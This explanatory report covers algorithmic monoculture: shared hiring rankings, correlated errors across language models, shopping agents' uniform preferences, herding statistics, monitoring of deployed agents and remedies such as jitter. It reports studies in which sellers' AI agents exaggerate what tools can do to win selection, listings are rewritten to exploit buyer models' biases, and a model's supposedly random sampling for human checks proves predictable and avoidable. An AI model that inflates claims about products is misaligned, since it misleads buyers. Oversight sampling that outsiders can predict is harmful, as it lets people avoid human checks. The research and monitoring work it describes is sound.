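Traders who follow the same signal move the price against one another. Employers who follow the same ranking of job applicants pursue the same people, each of whom can take only one job. Shoppers and sellers face related problems when many of them rely on the same model.

### Two employers and one ranking

Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, asked whether employers can lose by sharing a ranking that is more accurate than their own judgment. In their model, two firms hire one person each:

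1. Each firm either ranks the candidates itself or uses an algorithm that gives every firm the same ranking. The algorithm is more accurate, but firms that rank for themselves make separate mistakes.
2. Chance decides which firm hires first.
3. That firm hires the candidate at the top of its ranking.
4. The other firm hires whoever is highest on its own ranking among those left.

If both firms use the algorithm, the firm that hires second gets its second-ranked candidate, and neither firm hires a strong candidate whom the algorithm wrongly ranked near the bottom. If the firms rank candidates independently, the second firm may notice that candidate.

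The model needs two conditions for both firms to end up worse off. First, when two equally accurate rankings disagree about who is best, the top candidate on either list must be better, on average, than the second candidate on the same list, so a fresh opinion helps. Second, a firm that hires later must do better if its rival used a less accurate ranking, because that rival leaves better people behind. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that when both conditions hold, for any level of human accuracy there is a more accurate algorithm that both firms would choose to use, although both would do better if neither used it.

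One of their examples has three firms and four candidates. Each candidate's quality is a random number between 0 and 1, so the best of the four averages 0.8 and the others 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2. Each pair of candidates that a ranking puts in the wrong order makes that ranking less likely, by a factor of 2 for the algorithm and 1.75 for a firm's own evaluator. The firms hire three of the four candidates, so the result depends only on who is left out. If all three firms use the algorithm, they leave out the candidate it ranks last, whose quality averages 0.347. The four candidates' average qualities add up to 2, so the hires average (2 − 0.347)/3, or 0.551. If the firms use separate evaluators, the candidate left out averages 0.343 and the hires average 0.552.

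The same model also gives the results when only some firms use the algorithm:

| Firms using the algorithm | Average quality of a hire |
|---|---|
| None | 0.552 for each firm |
| One | 0.571 for the firm using it |
| Two | 0.546 for the firm not using it |
| All three | 0.551 for each firm |

A firm gains 0.019 if it is the only one to adopt the algorithm and 0.005 if it is the last, so the one-agent test favours adopting it whatever the other firms do. But the firms do slightly worse when all three adopt it than when none does, so the shared-policy test favours separate evaluators.

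The loss is about 0.2 per cent, and it disappears if the algorithm's factor rises from 2 to 2.05. Kleinberg and Raghavan also give a case with two firms and three candidates in which the loss is about 4 per cent. In one standard model of ranking errors, sharing a ranking makes no difference. In another, with 15 candidates, the later firm can do better by using its rival's ranking than by using an equally accurate one of its own. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives a limit on the losses in a related hiring market and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. The hiring model is therefore better evidence that a shared ranking can do harm than that the harm is usually large.

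### How alike current models are

Employers that buy from different companies may still get similar rankings. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked among the wrong answers at random. In a second comparison, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the figures were 42 and 13 per cent. Some of this agreement probably arises because some wrong answers are more plausible than others.

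The researchers also had 20 language models rate 1,800 pairings of a CV with a job description, then used the ratings to simulate hiring. Each firm interviewed the top quarter of applicants. If 20 firms each chose a quarter of applicants at random, about 0.3 per cent of applicants would get no interview. When each firm used a randomly chosen model, about 20 per cent got none. The job was the same at every firm, so some of these applicants may have got no interview because they were a poor fit for it.

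Interviews are only part of hiring, because a firm whose first choice goes elsewhere can make another offer. Kim and colleagues simulated a full market in which every firm filled one post. Among the markets that used language models, firms were worst at hiring the best applicants when they all used the same model. But applicants who found work got jobs they liked more, because favoured applicants received several offers and could choose.

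Applying widely also helped less when firms shared a model. With random preferences, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one. When every firm used the same model, they were only about twice as likely, because their extra applications mostly got the same result.

Firms did best when each used one of five recent models from different companies. Those models' errors were more correlated than those of randomly chosen models, but their greater accuracy outweighed the lost variety. The single shared model was picked at random from the 20, so the comparison doesn't show how firms would do if they all shared the best one.

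Models also give similar answers when a question has no right answer. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations and tested more than 70 models on 100 of them. They scored how similar each pair of answers was in meaning, with 1 as the maximum. For the 25 models they report in detail, 50 answers from the same model to the same request had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. Two models from Alibaba's Qwen family wrote the same motto for a self-help page, word for word.

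Answers to the same request will share a topic and vocabulary, so these scores need to be compared with those for answers that respond to the same request with different ideas. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) measured such pairs and found that between 20 and 32 per cent also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so there still seems to be a real effect, but it is smaller than the raw scores suggest.

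Both teams asked models for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues described two visible clusters of answers, one comparing time to a river and the other to a weaver. Schaeffer and colleagues found that 80.5 per cent of 750 answers from 15 newer models mentioned a river, while the rest used many different images. But answers about time were among the least varied across the 12 topics they tried, and changing the prompt reliably produced more varied answers.

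Neither study collected answers from people. Ballestero and colleagues collected them for simpler questions, such as naming a city, and found that different models agreed with each other far more often than people did. The effect on people who write with AI may be shallower. In *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, Burtch (2026) examined code that people submitted to contests on Kaggle between 2019 and mid-2026. The wording of the code became more similar, but he found no evidence that the approaches did.

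### What shopping agents buy

When shoppers ask an agent to choose a product, the model's preferences can determine demand. For *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?*, Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) built a mock online shop that displayed eight products at a time and shuffled their positions. Claude Sonnet 4 chose one Fitbit watch 45 per cent of the time, while GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each chose it about 25 per cent of the time. The agents never bought some brands of stapler.

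Sales would therefore depend partly on which model most shoppers used, and could change suddenly when that model was updated. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, market shares shifted substantially, and the model went from favouring products in the bottom row to favouring those in the top row.

The shopping prompt described a customer with no particular requirements and asked for something suitable for a typical person. Real customers have budgets and tastes, so the experiment probably overstates how concentrated their purchases would be. It also lacked a human comparison. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (2026) cites early evidence that agents' demand is more uniform than people's, but says the consequences for markets are underexplored.

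In a later simulation that let prices respond, *When Shippers Become Algorithms* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) had 50 agents choose among 20 freight carriers every day for 30 days. Ten agents prioritised cost, ten reliability, and the rest capacity, specialist routes or a balance. Despite these different priorities, the most popular carrier received between 14 and 37 of the 50 first choices on the first day, depending on the run. When GPT, Claude and Gemini agents faced the same set of carriers, they most often picked the same one. In one set, it was the cheapest of the highly reliable carriers, which made it a sensible choice for a single shipper, but it could not serve them all.

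Full carriers then turned loads away and raised their prices, which spread demand to other carriers. In one run, the favourite's share of first choices fell from 74 to about 12 per cent. However, the average price rose from 0.53 to 0.96, and the shippers' net benefit halved.

By the last week of that run, agents that put cost first were using cheap carriers, while those that put reliability first were using expensive ones. In another run, one carrier kept its lead and received 58 to 68 per cent of first choices from the groups that cared about reliability, capacity or specialist routes, but none from the agents that put cost first. Users' different priorities can keep choices varied even when a model strongly favours one option.

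Mixing models from the three companies had no clear effect on concentration, although five runs could easily be too few to detect a modest one. The models rated the same carrier best, so mixing them could add little variety.

### Writing for the buyer's model

A seller can profit from knowing which model its customers use. Human shoppers' biases vary from person to person, but *Vertical tacit collusion in AI-mediated markets* (2026) argues that an AI agent's biases are uniform, so a listing that exploits one of them will work the same way across millions of purchases.

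Allouah and colleagues tested this by having an AI agent rewrite one product's description, with instructions not to invent features. The product's market share rose by an average of 2.7 percentage points among Claude Sonnet 4 buyers, 4.8 among Gemini 2.5 Flash buyers and 5.6 among GPT-4.1 buyers. Three quarters of the rewrites had no statistically significant effect, but the best raised a phone cover's share by 23.6 points.

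The value of such a rewrite depends on how many buyers use the model. Suppose customers buy 10,000 kettles a month, a seller earns $5 on each, and a rewrite raises its share by 5.6 points among buyers who use one model, without affecting anyone else. If s is the share of buyers who use that model, the seller's extra monthly profit is

10,000 × $5 × 0.056 × s = $2,800s.

That is $140 if 5 per cent of buyers use the model and $1,680 if 60 per cent do. If keeping the description tuned to the model costs $500 a month, the work pays once more than about 18 per cent of buyers use the model. Sellers therefore have a financial reason to tailor descriptions only to widely used models.

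The gain also depends on how many rival sellers do the same. In *Toolflation*, Tang, Bai and colleagues (2026) studied this with real software tools that collect data from Amazon or Instagram. Ten tools competed on each platform to answer 360 questions, such as the price of a product. The researchers had already run every tool on every question, so they knew which tools could answer. Buyers' agents saw only a short description of each tool, written by a seller's agent that was told only to get the tool selected more often.

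With all five models tested, sellers began to claim more for their tools, including data that the tools mostly failed to return. With four of the models, the exaggeration stayed mild and buyers still chose capable tools. Sellers running Gemini 3.8 Flash copied the wording of the most popular tools until the descriptions were nearly interchangeable. Buyers then chose largely by position in the list. Their success rate fell from 89 to about 30 per cent on Amazon, where random choice would have given 28 per cent, and from 77 to 40 per cent on Instagram.

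The inflated claims changed which tools buyers chose, rather than cancelling out. In the markets where buyers' success collapsed, tools that could answer almost nothing won between a quarter and two fifths of the choices, so their sellers benefited from the exaggeration. The most capable tool lost at least ten percentage points of market share in seven of the ten combinations of platform and model.

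All the sellers in a market ran the same model, and Tang and colleagues didn't vary how many of them exaggerated. The experiment therefore shows the result of full adoption, but not how the payoff changes as more sellers exaggerate. Buyers had no memory, ratings or brand names to go by. A real buyer would probably stop using a tool after a few failures, which should limit the exaggeration and the damage.

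Sellers may also compete on speed. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated markets in which customers' agents negotiated with the agents of restaurants and building contractors. The customers' agents accepted the first offer 60 to 100 per cent of the time and hardly ever accepted the third. If most buyers behave this way, a restaurant gains more by replying faster than by improving its food or cutting its prices, but a faster system may not be worth its cost if few buyers do.

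Lengthening the list of search results from three businesses to a hundred made the agents' purchases 4 per cent worse for GPT-4o and 65 per cent worse for Claude Sonnet 4. The models in this study are now old, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully.

People who shop without an agent can be affected too. *Who Keeps the Gains from Personal AI Assistants?* (2026) describes an earlier simulation in which airlines came to earn add-on fees only from human customers as booking bots spread.

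### Recommenders that learn from their own results

Recommendation systems raised similar concerns before shopping agents existed. A recommender influences what people choose, and developers then use those choices to train its next version. *How Algorithmic Confounding in Recommendation Systems Increases Homogeneity and Decreases Utility* (Chaney, Stewart and Engelhardt, 2017) simulated this loop with communities of 100 users whose true tastes the researchers knew. It compared several common recommenders with random suggestions and with an ideal system based on those true tastes.

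The loop made users' choices more alike without a matching gain in enjoyment, and repeated training strengthened the effect. Users who benefited least from the system tended to be those whose choices had become most like other people's. The simulation assumed fixed tastes, so it shows how recommendations can change behaviour without changing what people want.

*Filter Bubble or Homogenization?* (2024) distinguishes the variety in one person's choices from the variety across the population. The two can move in opposite directions. Suppose ten people each read ten books a year, each person sticks to a different genre, and one of them reads thrillers. A recommender then persuades the other nine to replace half their books with thrillers. Those nine now read two genres instead of one, but thrillers' share of all books read has risen from 10 to 55 per cent.

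Barlacchi, Lalli and colleagues (2025), in *A Simulation Framework for Studying Systemic Effects of Feedback Loops*, simulated recommenders using Amazon purchase data. Individual customers bought a wider range of products, while total demand became concentrated on a few popular ones. Customers' purchases grew more alike over time with only some of the recommenders, so personalisation can keep them different even as demand shifts towards bestsellers.

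The wider range of choices may not last. *The Diversity Paradox revisited* (2026) reports simulations in which a fixed share of users followed recommendations while the feedback loop ran. Each person's choices became less varied over time with every recommender and data set tested. Comparing high and low adoption at a single moment could miss this decline.

### When one accurate system is better

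In *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, Hedden and Raghavan (2026) argue that critics have exaggerated the problem. They doubt that sharing a system makes a person more likely to be refused everywhere, and they find the remaining objections too weak to condemn monoculture in general.

When decision-makers use different systems, a person wrongly rejected by one may be accepted by another, but so may a person who was rightly rejected. Suppose five lenders assess the same applicants. They can either share one system that is right 90 per cent of the time, or each use a separate system that is right 80 per cent of the time and makes independent errors.

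| Outcome | One shared system | Five separate systems |
|---|---|---|
| All five refuse a reliable borrower | 10% | 0.03% |
| At least one accepts an unreliable borrower | 10% | 67% |

Separate systems are better if the main harm is wrongly shutting someone out, and the shared system is better if a single wrong approval causes most of the harm. Real models' errors are correlated, so switching from one model to several would change both figures less than in the table.

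Shared and separate rankings compare differently when firms compete for something scarce. Two firms can't hire the same person, whereas a lender can usually approve a borrower whatever other lenders decide. Even when firms compete, a shared ranking is better for them if it is accurate enough, as the three-firm example shows. Separate rankings are more likely to be worthwhile when they are about as accurate as the shared one and their errors differ.

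A shared system can also become less accurate once people learn what it rewards. In Tang and colleagues' experiment, the buyers' agents were right 89 per cent of the time on Amazon while they read the vendors' original descriptions. An employer or shopper comparing systems therefore needs to measure accuracy after applicants or sellers have had time to adapt.

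## Watching agents already in use

Tests run before an agent's release can go out of date as sellers rewrite their listings, developers update their models and users switch agents. Operators of markets, servers and platforms therefore also have to monitor agents in use, usually without controlling them and often without knowing which models power them.

### From logs to an alarm

1. Choose the population and the time window. The population should include every agent that competes for the same customers or uses the same resource. The window should be about as long as the harm takes to develop, which was minutes in the flash crash of 2010 and days in October 1987.
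2. Record which model and version each agent runs, which data feeds it reads, and when each update arrived.
3. Measure joint action. In each window, count how many agents acted at all and what share of them chose each option.
4. Estimate how much joint action a common shock, such as a piece of news, would have produced anyway.
5. Set an alarm level from the agents' own history, and decide beforehand what an alarm will lead to.

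Measuring over too long a window hides activity. *Mutual Fund Herding and the Impact on Stock Prices* (Wermers, 1999) inferred American mutual funds' trades from their holdings at the end of each quarter, so it missed any shares that a fund bought and resold within a quarter. Wermers judged these to be a small minority of mutual funds' trades, but they could be most of a trading agent's.

Allowing for common shocks, such as news that reaches all the agents, is the hardest part. One approach is to compare copies of a model with other agents that had the same news. If half of each group normally buys a share, but one day 70 per cent of the copies and 62 per cent of the other agents buy it, the news probably accounts for 12 of the copies' 20 extra percentage points. The other 8 may come from the model, or from differences between its users and those of the other agents.

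Four signals are worth collecting, and each has a different blind spot:

| Signal | What it needs | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Provider concentration | The model behind each agent | Different models that act alike, and copies that act differently |
| Correlation of actions | Logs of individual agents over many windows | Joint moves that have not happened yet |
| Timing | Precise, synchronized clocks | Slow build-ups over days or weeks |
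| Total flow | Only the sum of orders or requests | Who is responsible, and whether they will do it again |

Provider concentration is the only one of the four that can give a warning before agents act together. Correlation can give an effective number of independent decision-makers, but only for the situations in the logs. Total flow is easy to measure and directly relevant to a server, which fails when too many requests arrive, regardless of who sent them. It is more useful when combined with information about the flow still to come. In October 1987, for example, the sales portfolio insurers had yet to make were more alarming than those they had already made.

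### A herding measure worked through

Economists have measured joint trading for decades with a statistic from Lakonishok, Shleifer and Vishny (1992), in *The Impact of Institutional Trading on Stock Prices*, who studied 769 mostly pension funds. If B of the N investors active in a share are buyers, and p is the proportion that normally buy, the measure is

H = |B/N − p| − E|B/N − p|.

The first term is the distance between the actual and the normal share of buyers. The second is the average distance that chance alone would produce if N investors each bought independently with probability p.

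Suppose 70 of 100 active agents buy when half normally do. The first term is 0.20. A hundred fair coins miss an even split by about 4 on average, so the second term is 0.04, and H is 0.16. The correction for chance is larger in small groups:

| Active agents | Share buying | Expected by chance | H |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.70 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| 100 | 0.70 | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| 1,000 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.19 |

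A value of H for one share in one window is hard to interpret without knowing how many agents traded. Among 100 independent agents, a split of 70 to 30 or wider happens in about one in 13,000 windows. Among ten independent agents, eight or more take the same side in 11 per cent of windows, which gives an H of at least 0.18.

Researchers therefore usually average H over many shares and periods. According to *The IMF on Asset Management*, an article from the American fund industry's association (ICI), the pension funds' average was 0.027, which Lakonishok and colleagues seem to have considered low. Wermers found only a slightly higher average among mutual funds, though it was much higher in small companies' shares and among funds that invest for growth. An average of 0.16 would be about six times the pension funds' figure. A monitor should also calculate H separately for each model.

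Researchers usually estimate p from the same data, as the proportion of buyers across all shares in the period. This is a serious weakness because H then misses a shift towards buying or selling that affects all shares equally. If 70 per cent of agents buy every share on the same day, p becomes 0.70 and H falls slightly below zero. H would also miss a crash in which agents sell everything at once. Estimating p from earlier, quieter periods avoids this problem. H also ignores how many agents are active, so it stays near zero if ten times as many as usual trade but half of them buy.

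The Bank of England working paper *Why you should not use the LSV herding measure* (Jurkatis, 2022) proved that H underestimates the excess it is supposed to measure. In its simulations the shortfall was between 20 and 100 per cent. In the example of 100 agents, if 40 are copies that all buy and 60 toss coins, the copies add 20 buyers to the 50 expected, and the true excess is 0.20. H averages only 0.16 because it subtracts the full allowance for chance, although chance now reduces the imbalance as often as it increases it. If only ten agents are copies, the true excess is 0.05 and H averages about 0.017.

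The size of the error depends on the number of agents. If copies that always buy make up 40 per cent of a market, H doubles from 0.08 to 0.16 as the market grows from ten agents to 100, although nobody's behaviour has changed. Someone tracking H while agents are becoming more common could mistake this increase for a trend in behaviour. Jurkatis recommends using H only to test whether trades are more lopsided than independent choices would be, and says that other tests do this better.

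Despite its name, the measure detects any kind of synchronization. Wermers lists four reasons why fund managers might trade together: fear of standing out, analysis of the same indicators, inferences from better-informed managers' trades, and a common dislike of certain kinds of share. Only the first and third involve following others. Wermers found that shares the funds had bought together did better over the next six months than those they had sold together, by 4 per cent, and the price changes appeared to last. This suggests the funds were acting on real information. In August 2007, by contrast, prices rebounded within days of the forced sales.

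### Why observation rarely shows the cause

The economist Charles Manski calls the general difficulty the reflection problem. In *Identification Problems in the Social Sciences and Life* (2006), he compares it to watching a person and their mirror image move at almost the same moment. However long they watched, someone who knew nothing about optics could not tell whether the image caused the person's movements or followed them, or whether both were responding to something else.

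Two causes can produce identical data. For example, suppose trading agents all read the same news, which has strength z, and buy an average amount m.

- In one population, each agent buys z and ignores the others.
- In the other, each agent buys 0.5z because of the news and adds half of the group's average, so m = 0.5z + 0.5m, which gives m = z.

Every agent in both populations buys z, whatever the news, so no amount of trading data from such days can show which population a monitor is watching.

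An intervention can tell the two populations apart. If someone withholds the news from a random half of the agents, the uninformed agents in the first population buy nothing. Those in the second still buy 0.25z, because they respond to the average purchase, which has fallen to 0.5z.

Manski (1991), in *Identification of Endogenous Social Effects*, proved that observation is enough to measure a group's influence on its members in some cases where members differ in their own circumstances and groups differ in their averages. Trading agents might meet these conditions if each one reads somewhat different news and some groups get better news than others. A monitor could then estimate how much an agent's purchases depend on its own news and how much on the group's. But the monitor would need to know which agents watch which, and Manski also proved that it cannot learn this from behaviour alone.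 The method also assumes that no unrecorded cause, such as a common model, affects the whole group.

Timing can rule out imitation but rarely prove it. If agents check one another's actions once a minute and a thousand of them act within the same second, they can't be copying each other. If they act one after another, they may be copying, or some may have slower connections to the same feed.

Outages and updates are more informative because they are usually unrelated to the day's news. The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates national financial authorities, cites a 2024 paper by Cheng, Lin and Zhao that found links between ChatGPT outages and changes in trading volume, price variation and dealing costs. This is evidence that some investors relied on ChatGPT, but not that it made them trade in the same direction. To test that, a monitor would need to compare how similar ChatGPT users'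 trades were before, during and after an outage.

### Field trials that vary the adoption share

A more reliable method is to randomize twice. The experimenter randomly assigns each of many separate markets a share of agents that will adopt the behaviour, then randomly chooses which agents in each market adopt it. Because the markets otherwise differ only by chance, the experimenter can compare them to see what happens at each share.

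Crépon, Duflo and colleagues (2012), in *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, used this design to test intensive counselling for young graduates looking for work in France. In each of 235 local labour markets, they assigned 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100 per cent of eligible job seekers to be offered counselling. After eight months, graduates with an offer were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than those without one in the same areas. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have a stable job than graduates in areas with no counselling. Most of the apparent benefit therefore seems to have come at the expense of other job seekers. *Job Placement and Displacement* (2013), a summary from the team's research network, J-PAL, reports that the loss to those without an offer was 7.7 points in the most competitive job markets.

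Baird, Bohren and colleagues (2017), in *Optimal Design of Experiments in the Presence of Interference*, define what such a trial can measure. Their "value of treatment" is the gap between treated and untreated people at a given share, and their "total causal effect" compares the average over everyone with the average in untreated markets. For AI agents in large markets, the first is the payoff curve and the second is the result of the shared-policy test. These invented results, in dollars per agent, show how the two can differ:

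| Adoption share | Adopters earn | Others earn | Payoff curve | Average gain over markets with no adopters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | – | 10.00 | – | 0 |
| 25% | 8.25 | 9.00 | −0.75 | −1.19 |
| 50% | 8.50 | 8.00 | +0.50 | −1.75 |
| 75% | 8.75 | 7.00 | +1.75 | −1.69 |
| 100% | 9.00 | – | – | −1.00 |

The payoff curve crosses zero between 25 and 50 per cent adoption, and linear interpolation puts the tipping share at 40 per cent. Yet full adoption leaves everyone a dollar worse off than no adoption. An ordinary trial that gave the behaviour to half the agents in every market would show adopters earning 50 cents more than the rest, but would not reveal this loss. When a market has only a few agents, the experimenter should compare its adopters with non-adopters in markets that have one fewer adopter.

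Such trials need many markets, because the outcomes of agents in the same market are correlated. If the correlation is 0.3, 50 markets of 1,000 agents give about as much information on average earnings as 166 independent agents. The earnings gap between adopters and others in the same market is easier to measure, because anything that affects both groups equally cancels out.

Baird and colleagues calculate that the best two shares for measuring a straight-line slope are about 15 and 85 per cent if outcomes are uncorrelated, and further apart if they are correlated. But detecting a bend takes at least three shares between 0 and 100 per cent, and spreading the markets over more shares makes each estimate less precise.

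The share an experimenter assigns may also be far from the true share in the population. Baird and colleagues mention a study that offered a programme to 80 per cent of the households in its sample, but the sample included only one household in four, so the true share was 20 per cent. Crépon and colleagues had a similar problem in a trial of job counselling. Eligible graduates were on average only 19 per cent of young job seekers, so areas where 75 and 25 per cent of graduates were assigned counselling differed by just 9.5 points in the share of all young job seekers. Only about a third of those offered counselling enrolled, which reduced the difference to about 3 points. The researchers could show that counselling harmed others, but not how the harm changed with the share. Likewise, a developer whose model runs 30 per cent of a market's agents cannot raise the true share above 30 per cent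 by itself, and would not discover a tipping share of 40 per cent.

The design also assumes that what happens in one market doesn't affect another. French job seekers rarely moved, and the results held when Crépon and colleagues left out the region around Lille, where treated and untreated areas were adjacent. Software crosses borders more easily. If shops in one region raise their kettle prices, customers may order from another region, whose shops then earn more even though their agents haven't changed. If the behaviour costs non-adopters $2 each but also costs agents in the comparison markets 50 cents each, the trial would measure a loss of only $1.50. A shared server, a national price or an agent that works in several regions could cause the same problem, so experimenters should use markets with as few such links as possible.

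Liu and Shaikh (2026), in *Randomization Tests in Randomized Saturation Designs*, developed tests for these trials that remain valid with few markets. One tests whether the effect on every non-adopter stays below a chosen limit, which would suit a regulator that tolerates small losses. Another tests whether each non-adopter's outcome never gets worse as the share of adopters rises. The examples of the design in *Selective Randomization Inference for Interference* (2026) are cash transfers, school vouchers, job placement and loans, none of which involves AI agents. A platform that already releases features region by region could run such a trial fairly easily, though it should start with small markets if the behaviour might do damage.

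### What financial authorities can measure now

The Financial Stability Board's *Monitoring Adoption of Artificial Intelligence and Related Vulnerabilities in the Financial Sector* (2025) draws on a survey with 28 responses, from authorities in 19 jurisdictions and one international organisation. Most respondents collected some data on the use of AI, but only a few looked for correlated behaviour. Fewer than half collected data every year, and none did so more often. An annual survey can show that many banks depend on one provider, but it can't detect a change that arrives with a model update and spreads in a day.

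The Board says that direct measures, such as stress tests or data on how AI models interact, are not yet available. It proposes three indirect ones for correlated markets:

- how many institutions use each of the most popular models, and which features and training data those models have in common
- whether the use of AI in a particular activity goes with larger or more correlated price movements
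- how much AI systems in important markets can do without human approval

To measure dependence on providers, it suggests counting the critical services that rely on one company or on closely connected companies. It also suggests counting the systemically important institutions whose critical operations depend on outside AI services.

These indicators describe conditions in which agents might act alike, but the Board acknowledges that they reveal little about whether agents do. Authorities can't easily attribute a market movement to AI when they don't know who was using it, and a statistical link between AI use and volatility may have another cause or disappear when market conditions change. The Board found little evidence so far that AI-driven correlation affects markets, but this finding is hard to interpret because so few authorities are looking for such effects.

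Even the simplest indicator, the number of institutions using a model, is hard to measure. Authorities differ in how they define AI. After modifying an outside model, some firms still call it third-party, while others call it their own. Many surveys are voluntary, and firms whose business depends on AI may be the least willing to explain how they use it.

When answers are missing, Manski advises first working out what the data show without assuming anything about the missing answers. Suppose 30 per cent of agents in a market are known to run one model and 40 per cent don't disclose theirs. The model's true share is then between 30 and 70 per cent. If a behaviour has a tipping share of 40 per cent, the monitor can't tell whether an update to that model could push the market past it. If half of the silent agents disclosed their model, the range would narrow to 20 points, which might be enough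 to tell.

### False alarms and missing warnings

An alarm that treats agents' choices as independent coin tosses will go off too often, because real agents are never completely independent. Among 100 independent agents, a split of 70 to 30 happens once in 13,000 windows. With a correlation of only 0.01 between each pair of agents, it happens about once in 180. A monitor that checked 500 shares a day would then get nearly three alarms a day instead of one every 26 days. Alarm levels should therefore be based on the agents' past behaviour, and the monitor should reset them when a new model becomes popular.

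Most alarms will be false if real emergencies are rare. Suppose dangerous synchronization occurs on one day in 1,000, and an alarm catches every case but also goes off on 1 per cent of ordinary days. About ten of every 11 alarms will be false. A quick check, such as whether the agents run the same model, is therefore a better first response than halting a market at every alarm.

A record with no incidents is also weak evidence of safety. If 250 trading days pass without an incident, the true rate could still be as high as 1.2 per cent a day, or three incidents a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. That calculation assumes the agents stay the same, and a single update to them can make the record irrelevant.

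If a behaviour benefits agents only once a certain share of them adopt it (the tipping share), there may be no trend to detect before an update to a popular model pushes adoption past that share. Monitors can instead track the largest share of agents whose behaviour a single update could change, and compare it with tipping shares from laboratory tests. Models from different companies that respond alike should be counted together when calculating this share.

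The usual precaution of releasing an update to a few users first can give false reassurance. Suppose a behaviour pays only when at least 40 per cent of agents adopt it, and the developer's model runs 60 per cent of the agents. If 5 per cent of the agents in every market receive the new version, those that try the behaviour lose money, and it looks to the developer like a harmless mistake. If the developer instead releases the update to all its users in 5 per cent of the markets, adoption there passes 40 per cent and adopters gain. The developer can then see the behaviour while the other 95 per cent of markets still have the old version.

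## Choosing a remedy

When monitoring shows that agents are acting together and doing harm, the operator has to decide what to change. Random delays can spread out agents that crowd a server, but they would do little about sellers who all gain from a high price. The payoff curve and the cause of the synchronization narrow the choice:

| Problem | Remedies to try first | Likely side effect |
|---|---|---|
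| Crowding | Random delays, staggered timing, reservations or a charge | Waiting, and disputes over who gets a place |
| Harmful joint action with a tipping share | A lower reward or a higher cost for adopters | Useful cooperation may stop paying too |
| Imitation | Hiding others' choices until each agent has made its own | Agents also miss good information |
| Errors that copies share | Different models or inputs | Lower accuracy if the added models are worse |
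| Fast feedback | Slower reactions, varied triggers or a halt | A rush to act before the halt |

### Random delays

Network engineers faced the crowding problem long before AI agents did. In *Jitter*, Brooker (2015) describes a simulation by Sally Floyd and Van Jacobson in which computers sent one another routing messages at regular intervals. The computers started out of step but gradually synchronized, which caused bursts of congestion. Adding randomness to the timing prevented this.

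Something similar happens when a server fails and many agents retry. Under the usual rule, exponential backoff, an agent might wait one second after its first failure, two after the second and four after the third. *Timeouts, retries, and backoff with jitter*, from the Amazon Builders' Library, explains that this isn't enough because agents that fail at the same moment also wait for the same time, so they collide again. Adding a random amount to each wait, known as jitter, spreads out their retries.

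Suppose ten agents' requests fail together, and the server can handle one request in each slot of a tenth of a second. If two or more requests arrive in the same slot, they all fail. Without jitter, all ten agents retry in the same slot every time and none succeeds. With jitter, each agent picks one of k slots at random and succeeds if none of the other nine picks the same slot, which has probability (1 − 1/k)⁹.

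| Slots to choose from | Agents that succeed, on average |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0 |
| 10 | 3.9 |
| 20 | 6.3 |
| 100 | 9.1 |

A window of 100 slots prevents most collisions but makes agents wait about five seconds on average. Doubling the window after each failure is a compromise. About four agents succeed in the first ten slots, and about five of the remaining six succeed in the next 20, so few wait long.

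*Exponential Backoff in Distributed Systems* reports a test in which many clients submitted jobs to one queue. When clients retried at fixed intervals, the queue stopped completing jobs with more than about 400 clients, while a method modelled on Ethernet's backoff kept it working. *ContinuityBench* (Pandey and Singh, 2026) reports the same problem with AI services. When 100 conversations moved at once from a failed provider to a backup, retries at fixed intervals kept the backup permanently over its limit. Exponential backoff with jitter fixed the problem. Pandey and Singh both work for Metriqual, which makes software for switching between providers in this way.

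Delaying requests can't fix a lasting shortage of capacity. In *What is Backoff For?* (2022), Brooker points out that if very many independent users each send an occasional request, making them wait only postpones the same work. Retries can also multiply the work. If a request passes through five layers of software and each layer tries three times, the last layer may receive 243 (3⁵) requests instead of one. An operator facing a long overload therefore has to limit the number of retries as well as spread them out.

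Staggering can prevent the first collision too. Anthropic's coding tool, Claude Code, can run tasks on a schedule, and many users would naturally choose times such as nine o'clock. Claude Code starts most recurring tasks late, by up to half the interval between runs, with a maximum of 30 minutes. An hourly task is late by the same amount each time. Amazon's engineers also prefer a fixed offset for each machine, because any remaining overload then recurs in a pattern they can trace.

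The random numbers should come from ordinary code, since a language model may base its choice on something that other agents share or that an outsider can predict. Ezaki and colleagues asked models to send a random 1 per cent of customer requests to a person for checking. In one test, GPT-6 Sol picked 17 of 1,008 requests, a plausible number, but all 17 were among the 18 whose identifiers fell in the lowest 1 per cent of the possible range. A customer who knew this and could choose an identifier could avoid the checks. When the researchers told models not to use the identifier or any other field, the models selected no requests.

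Putting a random number in each prompt worked much better. All four models followed the number in at least 1,004 of 1,008 cases. However, only six of those numbers required a check, so the test is weak evidence about rare events. Each agent also needs its own number, as the agents choosing between two servers did.

### Reservations and congestion charges

Random choice leaves places empty that a plan could fill. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) describes a game with equal numbers of diners and restaurants, in which each restaurant can serve one person and diners who choose the same one all go hungry. When many diners choose at random, about 37 per cent eat. The paper cites studies in which learning raised this to between 50 and 80 per cent. A reservation system could serve everyone, but someone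 has to run it and decide who gets the best places.

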